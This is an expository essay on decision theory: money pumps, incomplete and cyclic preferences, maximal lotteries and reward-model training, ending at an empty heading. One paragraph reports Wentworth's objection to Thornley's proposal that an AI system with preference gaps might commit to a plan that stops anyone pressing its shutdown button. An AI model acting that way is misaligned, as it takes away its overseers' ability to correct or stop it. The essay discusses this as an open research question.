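Suppose Ben has secured the legal career (A), and somebody offers to exchange it for the career as a clarinettist (B). If he accepts, he will get a second offer, to exchange B for the legal career minus 10 euros (A–). He knows about both offers from the start.

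| First offer | Second offer | Ben ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Never comes | A |
| Accepts | Refuses | B |
| Accepts | Accepts | A– |

Ben has no preference between A and B, or between B and A–, so his preferences don't stop him from accepting both offers. If he accepts both, he will have A– when he could have had A. Ruth Chang suggested this scheme in 1997. Unlike Ana's preferences, Ben's allow the loss without requiring it.

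Thornley's solution is that Ben can adopt a rule never to choose an option that is worse, by his own preferences, than one he has already turned down. Once he has turned down A, he won't take A–. He keeps the clarinet, and since he doesn't prefer A– to the clarinet, following the rule hasn't left him worse off by his own preferences.

According to Thornley, the rule will never make Ben act against a preference if three assumptions hold. His strict preferences must be transitive, he must know which offers are coming, and he must be able to predict his own later choices. Suppose the rule did conflict with a preference. Ben would have turned down some option X and would now face a choice between Y and Z. The rule would forbid Y because it is worse than X, leaving him with Z, which is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, so Ben would have predicted that both remaining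 options were worse than X and kept X. If he couldn't have predicted this, we can blame his loss on ignorance rather than on the gaps in his preferences.

Ana doesn't satisfy the first assumption. The rule would still save her a dollar in the dean's second scheme. By the third offer she would have turned down B, which she prefers to C, so the rule would require her to refuse C and keep A. But she prefers C to A, so unlike Ben, she can follow the rule only by overriding one of her preferences.

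### A pump for gaps

Gustafsson proposes a different way for Ben to escape Chang's scheme, which is to refuse the first offer. Accepting it can't lead to anything Ben prefers to A, and it might lead to A–. Gustafsson then argues that someone this cautious is vulnerable to a longer scheme. Ben holds A, and the following offers come in order until he accepts one:

1. Keep A and pay 10 euros.
2. Keep A and pay 20 euros.
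3. Exchange A for B.
4. Exchange A for B and pay 10 euros.

Ben might accept or refuse the fourth offer, since he has no preference between A and a clarinet career with 10 euros less. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave him with the clarinet and 10 euros less, and couldn't lead to anything he prefers to the clarinet alone. So, being cautious, he accepts the third offer. At the second offer, he might pay 20 euros or go on to take the clarinet. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost him 20 euros, and he doesn't expect it to lead to anything he prefers to paying 10. So he pays 10 euros to keep a career he could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

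The scheme fails under Thornley's rule. Ben won't pay 20 euros if he has already refused to pay 10, and he won't accept the clarinet with 10 euros less if he has already refused the clarinet. He can safely refuse the first offer because he will end up with A or B, and he doesn't prefer A– or anything else on the list to either of them.

Gustafsson considers a similar rule and objects that by the fourth offer the plain clarinet career is no longer available. He thinks a choice should depend only on the options still open, so Ben should ignore the lost option just as he should ignore money already spent. On this view, Ben could take the worse version of the clarinet career without being irrational, because he has no preference between the two options that remain. Rationality would then not require him to follow the rule.

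Thornley's argument doesn't depend on the rule being a requirement. He asks whether a capable agent with gaps in its preferences will pursue dominated strategies, and such an agent has good reason to adopt a rule that prevents them without giving up anything it prefers. Ben may still lose money if he has no such rule or abandons it halfway, but the gaps don't by themselves make him defeat his own aims.

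This disagreement matters because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity rely on completeness. His argument against cycles doesn't, so Ana is still exposed to a money pump whoever is right about Ben.

Gustafsson acknowledges that his case for continuity is weaker. A hospital manager who always puts expected deaths before cost would pay a fixed sum to remove any chance of a death, however small. Gustafsson regards this as almost a money pump, because the seller gives up almost nothing in return. But the trade leaves the manager better off by her own preferences.

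### Would Ben gain by filling the gaps?

An agent can also do badly by missing gains. Suppose Ben accepts an exchange only when he prefers what he would get to what he has. This protects him from ending up with A–. But suppose somebody offers him B for A and, if he accepts, will then offer him A plus 10 euros (A+) for B. Ben refuses the first offer, so he never receives the second and keeps A when he could have had A+.

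Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) uses this kind of case to argue that gaps do harm an agent. They treat an agent with gaps as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. John and David, who are sharing a pizza, both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. David likes anchovy best of all, and John likes it least. John therefore vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. As a result, they never go from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both would prefer to end up with pepperoni.

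They can do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. John agrees to give up his veto with one probability and David agrees to give up his with another. They choose the two probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before. If they would have got mushroom 40% of the time, anchovy 20% and pepperoni 40% without the contract, and the contract moves ten percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni, they now get 30%, 20% and 50%, which they both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent has an incentive to complete its preferences whenever it has a gap between one option and each of two others, and prefers one of those two to the other. Ben has such a gap between the clarinet and each of the two versions of the legal career.

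Thornley replies that the veto is to blame, not the gap. If Ben knows that both offers are coming, he can compare whole plans. Accepting both would give him A+, which he prefers to A, so he won't settle for A. He will take the clarinet and then either stop there or go on to A+, without having to rank the two careers. If he doesn't know about the second offer, he won't realise he has missed anything, so he has no incentive to change his preferences.

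Wentworth and Lorell admit that their committee is oddly inconsistent, since it looks ahead when it signs the contract but not when it trades. They point out that this could still describe a short-sighted agent whose preferences come from someone or something else, such as a designer, evolution or the process that trains an AI system. That seems right, but even a designer would need to know what sort of offers to expect. Thornley gives an example in which a short-sighted agent is equally likely to face either of two situations. Applied to Ben, choosing the clarinet in the first situation leads to an offer of A+, and choosing law in the second leads to an offer of an improved clarinet career. If he chooses law with probability *p*, his chance of missing a sure gain is

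0.5*p* + 0.5(1 – *p*) = 0.5.

The answer is the same whatever *p* is, so a designer who made Ben always prefer law, or always prefer the clarinet, wouldn't reduce the risk. Doing so helps only if one of the situations is more likely than the other.

### Petersen's proof

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns the idea of comparing whole plans into a general result. Petersen sets a demanding standard. Nobody can be able to force the agent into a sure loss, and the agent must also never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain when its preferences merely permit it to.

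Ben can meet this standard by following a rule Petersen calls *dynamic strong maximality*. At each point, he considers the plans that his preferences still allow and picks any that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier point. In Chang's scheme, he may plan to keep A, or to take B and stop. Once he has B, the rule still excludes A–, because A– was worse than A at the start. Petersen proves that the rule also works when chance affects what happens next.

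The proof doesn't require Ben's preferences to be complete, or even transitive, but they can't contain a cycle, even one in which some steps are indifferences. This is equivalent to requiring that he could extend them into a complete and transitive ranking. Ana couldn't extend hers this way, so the proof doesn't apply to her.

Petersen argues that Ben's preferences won't become complete in practice through *trammelling*, where each choice he makes restricts the next. Petersen's example is a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water. Unforeseen options complicate this, because past refusals may then settle a choice between two options that the agent doesn't rank. Even so, Petersen proves that some choices always remain open, however many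 the agent faces.

In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that this is the wrong thing to prove. Thornley had proposed training AI systems to have gaps in their preferences so that they would not resist shutdown. If a system picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it preferred that plan, it might pick one in which it prevents anybody from pressing the shutdown button. Knowing that it could have picked a different plan would be little comfort. This may be a serious problem for Thornley's proposal, but it isn't evidence that gaps are self-defeating. Ben loses nothing he wanted if he picks law and then behaves like someone who always preferred it.

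### What makes a loss a loss?

After one round with the dean, Ana has contract A and three dollars less. Almost everyone who writes about money pumps assumes she is worse off, but Grace asks why an agent in this position should agree. Ana does prefer A to A with three dollars less. She also thought each of the three exchanges was worth more than a dollar, and by those judgements she has improved her position three times. Those who call her worse off rely on the direct comparison and ignore the three exchanges, but she could equally well rely on the exchanges.

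Another of Grace's examples generalizes the difficulty. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. Then $1 is worth the same to her as $2, and further exchanges make any sum worth the same as any other. If she values a loaf of bread at $2, it is worth both one apple (at $2 each) and two apples (at $1 each), so her valuation of bread is inconsistent too. If everything she cares about can be exchanged in this way, her preferences give her as much reason to become less coherent as to become more coherent.

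Grace observes that slightly inconsistent people don't seem to regard everything as equally good, and that they tend to become more consistent over time. This is plausibly because they trust some of their preferences more than others. Someone who notices that she has paid three dollars for her own contract will probably doubt one of the exchanges before she doubts that she wanted the three dollars.

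A defender of money pumps can give the same answer about Ana. She has the same post as before and less money, so she is worse off in one respect that she cares about and better off in none. This seems a good answer, but it depends on her wanting money. Gustafsson remarks that freely losing money isn't irrational if you don't prefer having more of it. His principle against exploitation applies only to someone who prefers the original option to the same option at a cost. Yudkowsky likewise stipulates that Robert wants to save lives, and grants that logic alone could not prove that he must want to.

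Nobody can therefore use a money pump to show that Ana has no objective. If she wanted nothing, paying the dean three dollars would not be a loss to her, and there would be nothing to object to. Felix, who chooses jobs without regard for salary or title, might also lose money to the dean, but we would have no more reason to think he minded than to think he was pleased.

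## Can a best option exist when preferences are cyclic or incomplete?

An option is maximal for an agent if the agent strictly prefers no other option to it. Even if the dean stopped exploiting Ana and let her choose freely among the three contracts, none of them would be maximal for her. Ben, however, can find a maximal option among his careers.

Ana and Ben both have incoherent preferences, so incoherence alone can't explain why Ana is stuck. The economist Amartya Sen identified the relevant condition in work published in 1969 and 1971.

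### Acyclicity is enough

Every finite set of options contains a maximal one if and only if the agent's strict preferences are acyclic.

A preference cycle contains finitely many options, and for each of them the agent strictly prefers another option in the cycle. So none of them is maximal.

To prove the converse, suppose we start from any option in a finite set and, whenever the current option isn't maximal, move to one that the agent strictly prefers to it. If we never stop, we must eventually return to an earlier option, because the set is finite. The agent then strictly prefers each option on that loop to the one before it, which is a cycle. So without cycles we must stop, and we can stop only at a maximal option.

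The proof uses neither completeness nor full transitivity. If the drinker with the 1,000 cups of coffee can taste only differences of at least 50 grains of sugar, any of the 50 least sugary cups is maximal. Choosing a cup is easy, even though the drinker's indifference is intransitive. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, regard acyclicity as the furthest transitivity can be relaxed while remaining suited to optimisation.

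A similar procedure yields a utility function of a sort. We remove a maximal option from the set and give it the highest number, then do the same with what remains, using the next highest number, and so on. If the agent strictly prefers x to y, y can't be maximal while x is still there, so x comes out first and gets the higher number. Ben has no preference between the clarinet and his legal career, so the numbers may rank either one higher. But if he always chooses the option with the highest number, he will never choose one when he strictly prefers another on the menu, so he can optimise with a function that doesn't exactly match his preferences.

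Hara and colleagues prove something similar for lotteries. Suppose an agent's preferences over lotteries are complete, continuous and acyclic and satisfy independence, but are not transitive. Then there is at least one utility function such that, if a lottery has the highest expected utility, the agent prefers no other available lottery to it. But Hara and colleagues also construct such an agent that strictly prefers one bet to another but would sell the preferred bet for less.

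If the set of options is infinite, neither acyclicity nor coherence guarantees a maximal option. If Dora, whose preferences are coherent, could name any sum of money and receive it, she would prefer a larger sum to any she named. Acyclicity is enough if the set is *compact*, which for points in a plane means that it is bounded and includes its own edges, and if small enough changes to two options never abolish a strict preference between them.

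### What choosing looks like from outside

Sen also described the pattern of choices this produces. Brandl (2018), in *Zero-Sum Games in Social Choice and Game Theory*, explains that an agent can be described as always choosing maximal options according to acyclic preferences exactly when her choices satisfy two conditions. *Contraction* requires that if she would choose an option from a menu, she would still choose it after other options were removed. *Expansion* requires that if she would choose an option from each of two menus, she would also choose it from the two combined.

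Ana can't satisfy contraction, whichever contract she takes when all three are available. If she takes A, she ought to take it when only A and C are available, but she takes C. If she takes B, she ought to take it over A, but she takes A. If she takes C, she ought to take it over B, but she takes B.

A violation of contraction doesn't always mean that the chooser is confused, though. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) mentions a modest person who won't take the largest piece of cake. Offered a large, a medium and a small piece, he takes the medium one. If the large piece is already gone, he takes the small one. His choice depends on the menu because which pieces are modest to take depends on what else is available, and anyone who knows this can predict what he will do.

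### Maximal and best

An option is maximal if the agent strictly prefers no alternative to it, and best if the agent ranks it at least as high as every alternative. Suppose Ben can choose the legal career (A), the same career with an extra 10 euros (A+) or the clarinet (B). A+ and B are both maximal, but neither is best, because he ranks neither at least as high as the other. When preferences are complete, the maximal options are also the best ones. Dora's preferences are complete, so if she strictly prefers nothing to an option, she must rank it at least as high as every alternative.

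Sen thought it was often sensible to look for an outcome that no alternative is better than, rather than one that is at least as good as every alternative. Bales, Cohen and Handfield note in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that he gave this advice to consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, because there may be no outcome that is at least as good as all the others.

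This means there may be several answers. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a study of how far a donated liver should travel before doctors offer it to a patient. Researchers simulated hundreds of policies and compared them on total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance and how severely ill the recipients were. They could eliminate any policy that did worse than another on one of these measures and no better on the rest. Many policies remained, and the researchers left the choice among them to policymakers.

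The policies that pass such a test are *Pareto optimal*, but not necessarily maximal. As Wang points out, two Pareto-optimal options might be equally good, or neither better nor equal, or one might be far better than the other, and the test can't distinguish these cases. A policy that saves hundreds of lives and one that saves a few kilometres of transport could both pass, but for anyone who prefers one to the other, only the preferred one is maximal. Engineers often avoid the problem by adding up the objectives with fixed weights, as a self-driving car's planning software does with safety, comfort and progress. This gives each option a single score, but it assumes that every pair of options is comparable.

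### One agent, several utility functions

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the mathematician Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. He thought the other axioms also failed to describe real people, but he found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal. In his alternative theory, if an agent prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery gets a higher number, but the agent doesn't necessarily prefer a lottery because it has a higher number. In a 1964 correction to the paper, Aumann reported that one of his theorems was false as stated and needed either a stronger continuity assumption or preferences that a finite number of linear functions could define.

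Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that a set of utility functions can exactly represent preferences that may be incomplete. Their theorem applies when there are finitely many outcomes and the agent's preferences over lotteries are transitive and continuous and satisfy independence. The agent then ranks one lottery at least as high as another if and only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If the functions disagree about which of two lotteries is better, the agent doesn't rank them against each other.

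Two functions are enough to represent a simple version of Ben's preferences. Let B+ be the clarinet plus 10 euros, and suppose he could also become a journalist.

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Law (A) | 10 | 0 |
| Law plus 10 euros (A+) | 11 | 1 |
| Clarinet (B) | 0 | 10 |
| Clarinet plus 10 euros (B+) | 1 | 11 |
| Journalism | 4 | 4 |
| Even chance of A or B | 5 | 5 |
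| Even chance of A+ or B+ | 6 | 6 |

Both functions rank A+ above A, so Ben prefers A+ to A. They rank A+ and B differently, so he has no preference between those two. But they still rank some gambles the same way, so he has preferences there too. For example, he prefers an even chance of A+ or B+ to an even chance of A or B.

Hara and colleagues describe the functions as the agent's several "rational selves", each with a veto. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*, applies the same approach to bets on quantum measurements and points out that a condition on an agent's preferences as a whole may not hold for each function separately. This is a reason for caution about treating the functions as a literal lawyer and musician inside Ben. The set as a whole describes his preferences, but its members needn't correspond to anything he wants.

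The table also implies that Ben prefers tossing a coin between law and the clarinet to becoming a journalist, because the toss scores 5 on both functions and journalism scores 4. Yet he has no preference between journalism and law, or between journalism and the clarinet. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, objects to preferences like this. However the coin lands, Ben will become a lawyer or a clarinettist, and he prefers neither to being a journalist.

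Lederman proposes *Negative Dominance*, the principle that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Anyone with complete preferences who chooses at all sensibly already satisfies it. But Lederman proves that it conflicts with independence when preferences have enough gaps of a natural kind, and he constructs a consistent theory with Negative Dominance but without independence. On that theory, Ben may become a journalist even if he can toss a coin, whereas on the multi-utility theory journalism is maximal only if he can't.

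### Ben and the two boxes

Ben can't use orthodox decision theory to choose, because he has no single utility function. The philosopher Caspar Hare suggested a remedy called *prospectism*, which permits Ben to take an option if it maximises expected utility on at least one coherent way of filling in the gaps in his preferences.

Hare tested this with two closed boxes. One contains Ben's contract for the legal career and the other his contract for the clarinet, and a coin toss decided which contract went in which box. Ben sees somebody add 10 euros to the right-hand box. However we fill the gaps in his preferences, the right-hand box has the higher expected utility, because it offers an even chance of A+ or B+ while the other offers an even chance of A or B. So he must take the right-hand box. The multi-utility table leads to the same choice.

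Bales and colleagues think that Ben may take either box. If the legal contract is on the right, he is choosing between A+ and B. If the clarinet contract is on the right, he is choosing between B+ and A. He has no preference in either case, so he knows that he doesn't prefer what is in the right-hand box. They propose a principle called *Competitiveness*, under which an agent may take any option whose outcome is no worse than the alternatives in every possible state of the world.

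Hare's best argument compares this with a single box that contains one of the two contracts, again decided by a coin toss. Ben can take the box alone or the box with 10 euros. He obviously has to take the money, and his chances of getting A+, B+, A or B are the same as before. If those chances are all that matters, he must take the right-hand box too. Bales and colleagues reply that the single-box case is obvious because taking the money gives Ben something he prefers however the coin landed, not because of the chances. With two boxes, taking the money doesn't guarantee him something he prefers.

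They support this by replacing the coin with a die. Suppose the legal contract goes in the single box on a six and the clarinet contract goes in otherwise. Ben must still take the money. But when there are two boxes and the die decides what goes in the right-hand one, prospectism no longer requires him to choose that box. The left-hand box has a five in six chance of containing the legal contract, so it has the higher expected utility if we complete his preferences by ranking law far above the clarinet. With two boxes, prospectism requires him to take the money only when the odds are finely balanced, but our confidence that he must take it with a single box doesn't depend on the odds.

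Hare also argued more simply that the money is a reason to take the right-hand box and there is no reason to take the left. Bales and colleagues answer with an example in which goods interact. After a fire, a charity offers you two boxes. One holds a voucher for a suit shop, the other holds a voucher for a casual clothes shop, and the right-hand box also holds a dollar. If a coin landed heads, the suit voucher is in the right-hand box, the casual voucher is in the left, and each box also contains a suit. If it landed tails, the vouchers are swapped and there are no suits. You would like a suit together with casual clothes far more than anything else, and only the left-hand box can give you that. But each box offers the same chance of a suit and of each voucher, so if we count these goods separately, only the dollar distinguishes the boxes.

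This reply shows that we can't always count reasons one at a time, but the goods in Ben's boxes don't interact in this way, so Hare's simpler argument still has some force. Competitiveness also gives less guidance than prospectism. When each of two options does better in some state, as with carrying an umbrella and leaving it at home, neither is competitive, so the principle doesn't favor either. Bales and colleagues present it as a test for theories, not as a theory. Prospectism always permits at least one option when the number of options is finite, because at least one has the highest expected utility under each way of filling in the gaps in the agent's preferences.

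The dispute about Ben is whether he has one permissible choice or two. Either way, he has a permissible choice even though his preferences are incomplete. But a series of permissible choices can still cost him money if he ignores the options he has already turned down.

### A lottery for Ana

Suppose Ana can choose either one of her three contracts or a lottery over them. In 1982 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed a theory that allows cyclic preferences but still identifies an option for an agent like Ana to choose.

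An ordinary utility function gives a number to each option. Fishburn's function, φ, gives a number to each *pair* of options. φ(x, y) is positive if the agent prefers x to y, negative if she prefers y to x, and zero if she prefers neither. The function is *skew-symmetric*, meaning that φ(y, x) is always –φ(x, y). It is also *bilinear*, which means that we can compare two lotteries by pairing each outcome of one with each outcome of the other and averaging:

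φ(p, q) = Σ pₐ q_b φ(a, b),

where pₐ is the probability that lottery p gives to outcome a, and q_b the probability that q gives to b.

Suppose A beats B by 1 for Ana, B beats C by 2, and C beats A by 3. We can work out these strengths from her preferences over lotteries, much as we found Dora's utilities. Ana will be indifferent between B and a ⅔ chance of A (otherwise C), because ⅔ × 1 – ⅓ × 2 = 0, and between A and a ¼ chance of C (otherwise B), because ¼ × 3 – ¾ × 1 = 0. Only the ratios matter, so 10, 20 and 30 would do as well. Under Fishburn's theory, these two indifferences imply a third, between C and a ⅗ chance of B (otherwise A). If Ana were indifferent at some other probability, the theory would not fit her.

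An equal chance of each contract won't satisfy her, since she prefers B to it. Against that lottery, B scores ⅓ × (–1) + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 2 = ⅓. But consider a lottery that gives A a probability of ⅓, B ½ and C ⅙. Its scores against the three contracts are:

- against A, ½ × (–1) + ⅙ × 3 = 0
- against B, ⅓ × 1 + ⅙ × (–2) = 0
- against C, ⅓ × (–3) + ½ × 2 = 0

Any other lottery mixes these three contracts, so this lottery's score against it is an average of zeros. Ana therefore prefers no other option to this lottery, and it is the only lottery for which that is true. Each contract's probability is proportional to the strength of her preference between the other two. B gets the largest probability because her strongest preference is for C over A.

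Such *maximal lotteries* exist for any finite set of outcomes. To see why, imagine that two players each pick a lottery, p for the first and q for the second, and the second pays the first φ(p, q), or receives money if the number is negative. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any game like this, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player has a strategy that guarantees some average pay-off, and the two guaranteed pay-offs add up to zero. Here the players are in identical positions, so both guaranteed pay-offs must be zero. Some lottery therefore scores at least zero against every other. In rock, paper, scissors, that lottery gives each move an equal chance.

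Fishburn and Irving LaValle later extended the theory to choices without stated probabilities. In *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1987), the agent compares what two acts would yield in each state of the world, then averages those comparisons using her own probabilities for the states. *Decision Analysis under States-Additive SSB Preferences* (1987) shows that linear programming, a standard method for problems with many linear constraints, can find the optimal choices, so the calculation can be routine.

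### Why mixing works

The lottery can help Ana only if her preferences violate the independence axiom. Suppose they satisfied it. Any lottery over her contracts gives some probability to at least one of them, and for each contract there is another that she prefers. By independence, she would prefer a lottery that moved a little of that probability to the preferred contract. No lottery could be maximal, so randomising wouldn't help her.

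With the strengths above, she violates independence. She prefers A to B, but she prefers an even chance of B or C to an even chance of A or C. When the lottery with A is compared against the lottery with B, the four equally likely pairings score 1 (A against B), –3 (A against C), –2 (C against B) and 0 (C against C), which average –1. Anyone with cyclic preferences must violate independence in Fishburn's theory, because anyone who satisfies both his axioms and independence has transitive preferences and an ordinary utility function.

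Fishburn replaces independence and transitivity with weaker conditions, including continuity and a form of *convexity*. Convexity requires, for example, that if Ana prefers two lotteries to a third, she also prefers any mixture of the two to the third. The economist Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1971 that continuity and convexity guarantee a maximal option, even without numerical strengths of preference, if the available options form a compact set that includes all mixtures of its members.

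If Ana's preferences are convex and continuous, there is at least one lottery to which she prefers no other. To see why, we can draw the lotteries over three contracts as the points of a triangle. Suppose that for every point there were another that Ana preferred. Convexity and continuity would then let us choose a preferred point for each starting point so that moving the starting point slightly moved the chosen point only slightly. But any rule that sends each point of a triangle to a point of the same triangle without sudden jumps must leave at least one point where it is. Ana would have to prefer that lottery to itself, which is impossible.

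Economists cared about this because the mixtures don't have to be lotteries. The baskets of bread and wine that a shopper can afford also form a set of this kind, since a basket halfway between any two affordable ones is affordable too. So a shopper with intransitive preferences can have an affordable basket to which she prefers no other affordable one, and economists can study how her demand changes with prices. HET Website's *Incomplete and Intransitive Preferences* lists Sonnenschein and Wayne Shafer among those who tried to do without transitivity, and credits Andreu Mas-Colell with the breakthrough. In 1974 Mas-Colell proved that a market can reach equilibrium even if the traders' preferences are neither complete nor transitive. In equilibrium, supply meets demand and nobody prefers anything else they could afford.

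Hara and colleagues prove a similar result for games. If every player has complete, continuous and acyclic preferences that satisfy independence, the game has a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player would prefer to deviate alone. To prove this, they give each player one of the utility functions described earlier, whose maximum is always acceptable to that player, and apply John Nash's original theorem to those functions.

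### Training on cyclic judgements

Developers have a similar problem when they train language models on human judgements. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes the common method. People compare pairs of answers from a model and say which they prefer, and the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences by scoring each answer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. Numerical scores can't represent the cycles that can arise in the pooled judgements even when each person is consistent.

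In 2023 Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback. They train a model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, without scoring either answer separately. They then look for a way of answering that people would prefer at least half the time to any other. This is the equilibrium of a game between two answerers, the same kind of solution as Ana's lottery.

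Suppose people prefer the first of three answers to the second in 60% of comparisons, the second to the third in 70%, and the third to the first in 80%. The margins of victory are 20, 40 and 60 percentage points, in the same ratio as Ana's strengths of 1, 2 and 3. So the solution is to give the first answer a third of the time, the second half the time and the third a sixth of the time. People will prefer an answer drawn this way to the first answer, for example, with probability ⅓ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.4 + ⅙ × 0.8 = 0.5. No single answer does as well, because each loses to one of the others.

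The method can handle cyclic preferences, but it doesn't identify which answers people can't compare. Benavoli and colleagues point out that people who have to choose between such answers may choose differently on different occasions, and a system that assumes complete preferences will then treat their choices as irrational. If they choose at random, each answer wins about half the time, just as it would if people thought the two equally good. A training method that uses only these percentages can't distinguish the two cases.

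### Living with the result

Ana's maximal lottery depends on the strengths of her preferences as well as their directions. If she preferred each contract to the next by the same amount, this lottery would give all three an equal chance. If her preferences over lotteries violate Fishburn's conditions, there may be no maximal lottery.

Her choice also depends on the menu. If the dean withdraws C, which had only a one in six chance of being drawn, Ana will take A. The probability of A rises from a third to one, and that of B falls from a half to zero. Withdrawing C would not change the choice of Dora, who prefers A to B and B to C. Ana is still consistent in one respect, since she satisfies contraction when we count lotteries as options. This is because withdrawing C also removes the lottery she had chosen, and that lottery would still be maximal in any smaller menu that included it.

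The more serious difficulty comes after the draw. Brandl argues that an agent who could choose from all the mixtures at the start would take a maximal lottery and have no reason to exchange it, so a money pump would never start. That is true while Ana holds the lottery ticket. But once she draws B, she prefers A to it, and the dean can start the money pump unless the result is binding.

Brandl suggests that randomising makes sense when a decision is minor or comes up often. A language model may answer the same question thousands of times, in which case each answer appears in roughly the right proportion. But Ana will sign only one contract, and whichever she signs, she will prefer one of the others.

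## Can incoherent choices come from aims that are themselves clear?

Ana can't find a best contract, although the two things she wants from a job, prestige and money, seem clear. Other agents with clear aims also make cyclic choices, and some do so without having cyclic preferences.

### Noise

Suppose a tea taster likes Assam best, Ceylon next and Darjeeling least, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0. His tastes never change, but he is easily distracted. Offered teas x and y, he picks x with probability

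1 / (1 + eᵈ),

where *d* is the utility of y minus the utility of x. Under this *logistic rule*, bad mistakes are rarer than small ones. He picks the better of two neighbouring teas 73% of the time, and Assam over Darjeeling 88% of the time.

Suppose he makes each of the three choices once per round, independently. The probability that he picks Assam over Ceylon, Ceylon over Darjeeling and Darjeeling over Assam is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6.4%. The probability of the opposite cycle is 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.88, also about 6.4%. So his choices form a cycle in about 13% of rounds. Felix, who chooses at random, would produce a cycle in 25% of rounds, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

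Under the logistic rule, the two cycles are equally likely whatever the utilities are, because the odds of picking x over y depend only on the difference between their utilities, and the differences around any cycle add up to zero. So if Ana goes round her cycle far more often in one direction than in the other, this kind of noise can't explain it. Repeated choices also help an observer. If the taster chooses between Assam and Ceylon 25 times, he has a better than 99% chance of picking Assam more often.

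Economists often derive the logistic rule from a *random-utility model*, which adds a random amount to each utility and has the agent take the option with the higher total. If the model draws new amounts for every choice, the taster's choices form cycles as often as before. If it draws them once each morning, his choices within a day never form a cycle, because three fixed numbers always give a ranking, but his favourite may change from one day to the next.

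The taster who makes slips has coherent preferences but carries them out badly, so he is not a counterexample to the claim that objectives require coherent preferences, unless we follow Samuelson and define preferences by choices. Even then, we could say that he prefers whichever tea he picks more than half the time, which would make his preferences transitive again. His case does show that a few cyclic choices are poor evidence of cyclic preferences, which is one reason to be cautious about experiments on people and animals. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsiders more than 20 such studies and concludes that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals was still lacking.

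Noise can also give an agent a good reason to let its choices depend on the menu. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* considers people who can only estimate what their options are worth. Suppose a buyer can't tell which of two cameras is better, then notices a third that is worse than the first in every way but worse than the second in only some. She would never buy the third camera, but seeing that the first clearly beats it gives her a little evidence that the first is good, so she may reasonably choose the first.

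### A thrush's breakfast

Cycles can also appear when the agent makes no mistake. In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) modelled an animal that gains food at the highest possible rate. They found that its choices can violate both transitivity and the contraction condition, because a food on offer now may soon disappear and a better one may soon reappear. Foods can also differ in how long they take to eat, which the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* illustrates with fruit.

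A much simpler case shows how this works. Suppose a thrush wants as much energy as it can get in the next five minutes and can find only the following foods.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | When it escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moth | 3 | 2 | At once, unless the thrush takes it first |
| Worm | 2 | 1 | Just after 2 minutes |
| Snail | 5 | 3 | Just after 1 minute |

If the thrush sees a moth and a worm, it should start with the moth, because it can then catch the worm just in time and get 5 units. Starting with the worm would lose the moth. If it sees a worm and a snail, it should start with the worm and then eat the snail, which gives it 7 units. Starting with the snail would give it 5. But if it sees a snail and a moth, it can eat only one of them, so it should eat the snail, which is the bigger meal. So it takes the moth over the worm, the worm over the snail, and the snail over the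 moth.

If all three are there, the thrush should eat the worm and then the snail, so it starts with the worm, though it would start with the moth if the snail were absent. This violates contraction, but unlike Ana, the thrush has a best option when everything is available.

Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) quotes the economist Herbert Gintis, who was not surprised by the result of McNamara and colleagues. Gintis argued that such choices only seem intransitive because there are really more than three options. That is true of the thrush. When it appears to choose between a moth and a worm, it is choosing between a moth followed by a worm and a worm alone, and it ranks whole meals consistently by their energy. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* similarly points out that an animal can get information about what it will find next from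 the presence or absence of one food.

This looks like the trick that made Herb's choice of shares seem consistent, but here we knew what the thrush wanted before we looked at its choices, and energy explains why each choice changes with the options available. People can be in the same position. In a University of Bristol example, a small property developer renovates one house at a time. She might choose house B when only A and B are for sale, but choose A when a third house is also available, because renovations take different amounts of time.

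*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (2004) points out that the value of an option depends on the chooser's state as well as on the option. A bird that will starve overnight on a small, reliable meal may do better to gamble on a large one, while a well-fed bird has no need to. If birds are hungrier when an experimenter tests some pairs of foods than when testing others, the combined results may form a cycle even if every bird chose well. Houston, McNamara and Mark Steer showed in 2007 that an animal that maximises its fitness can choose intransitively when its choices depend on its energy reserves.

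### Whose goal is it?

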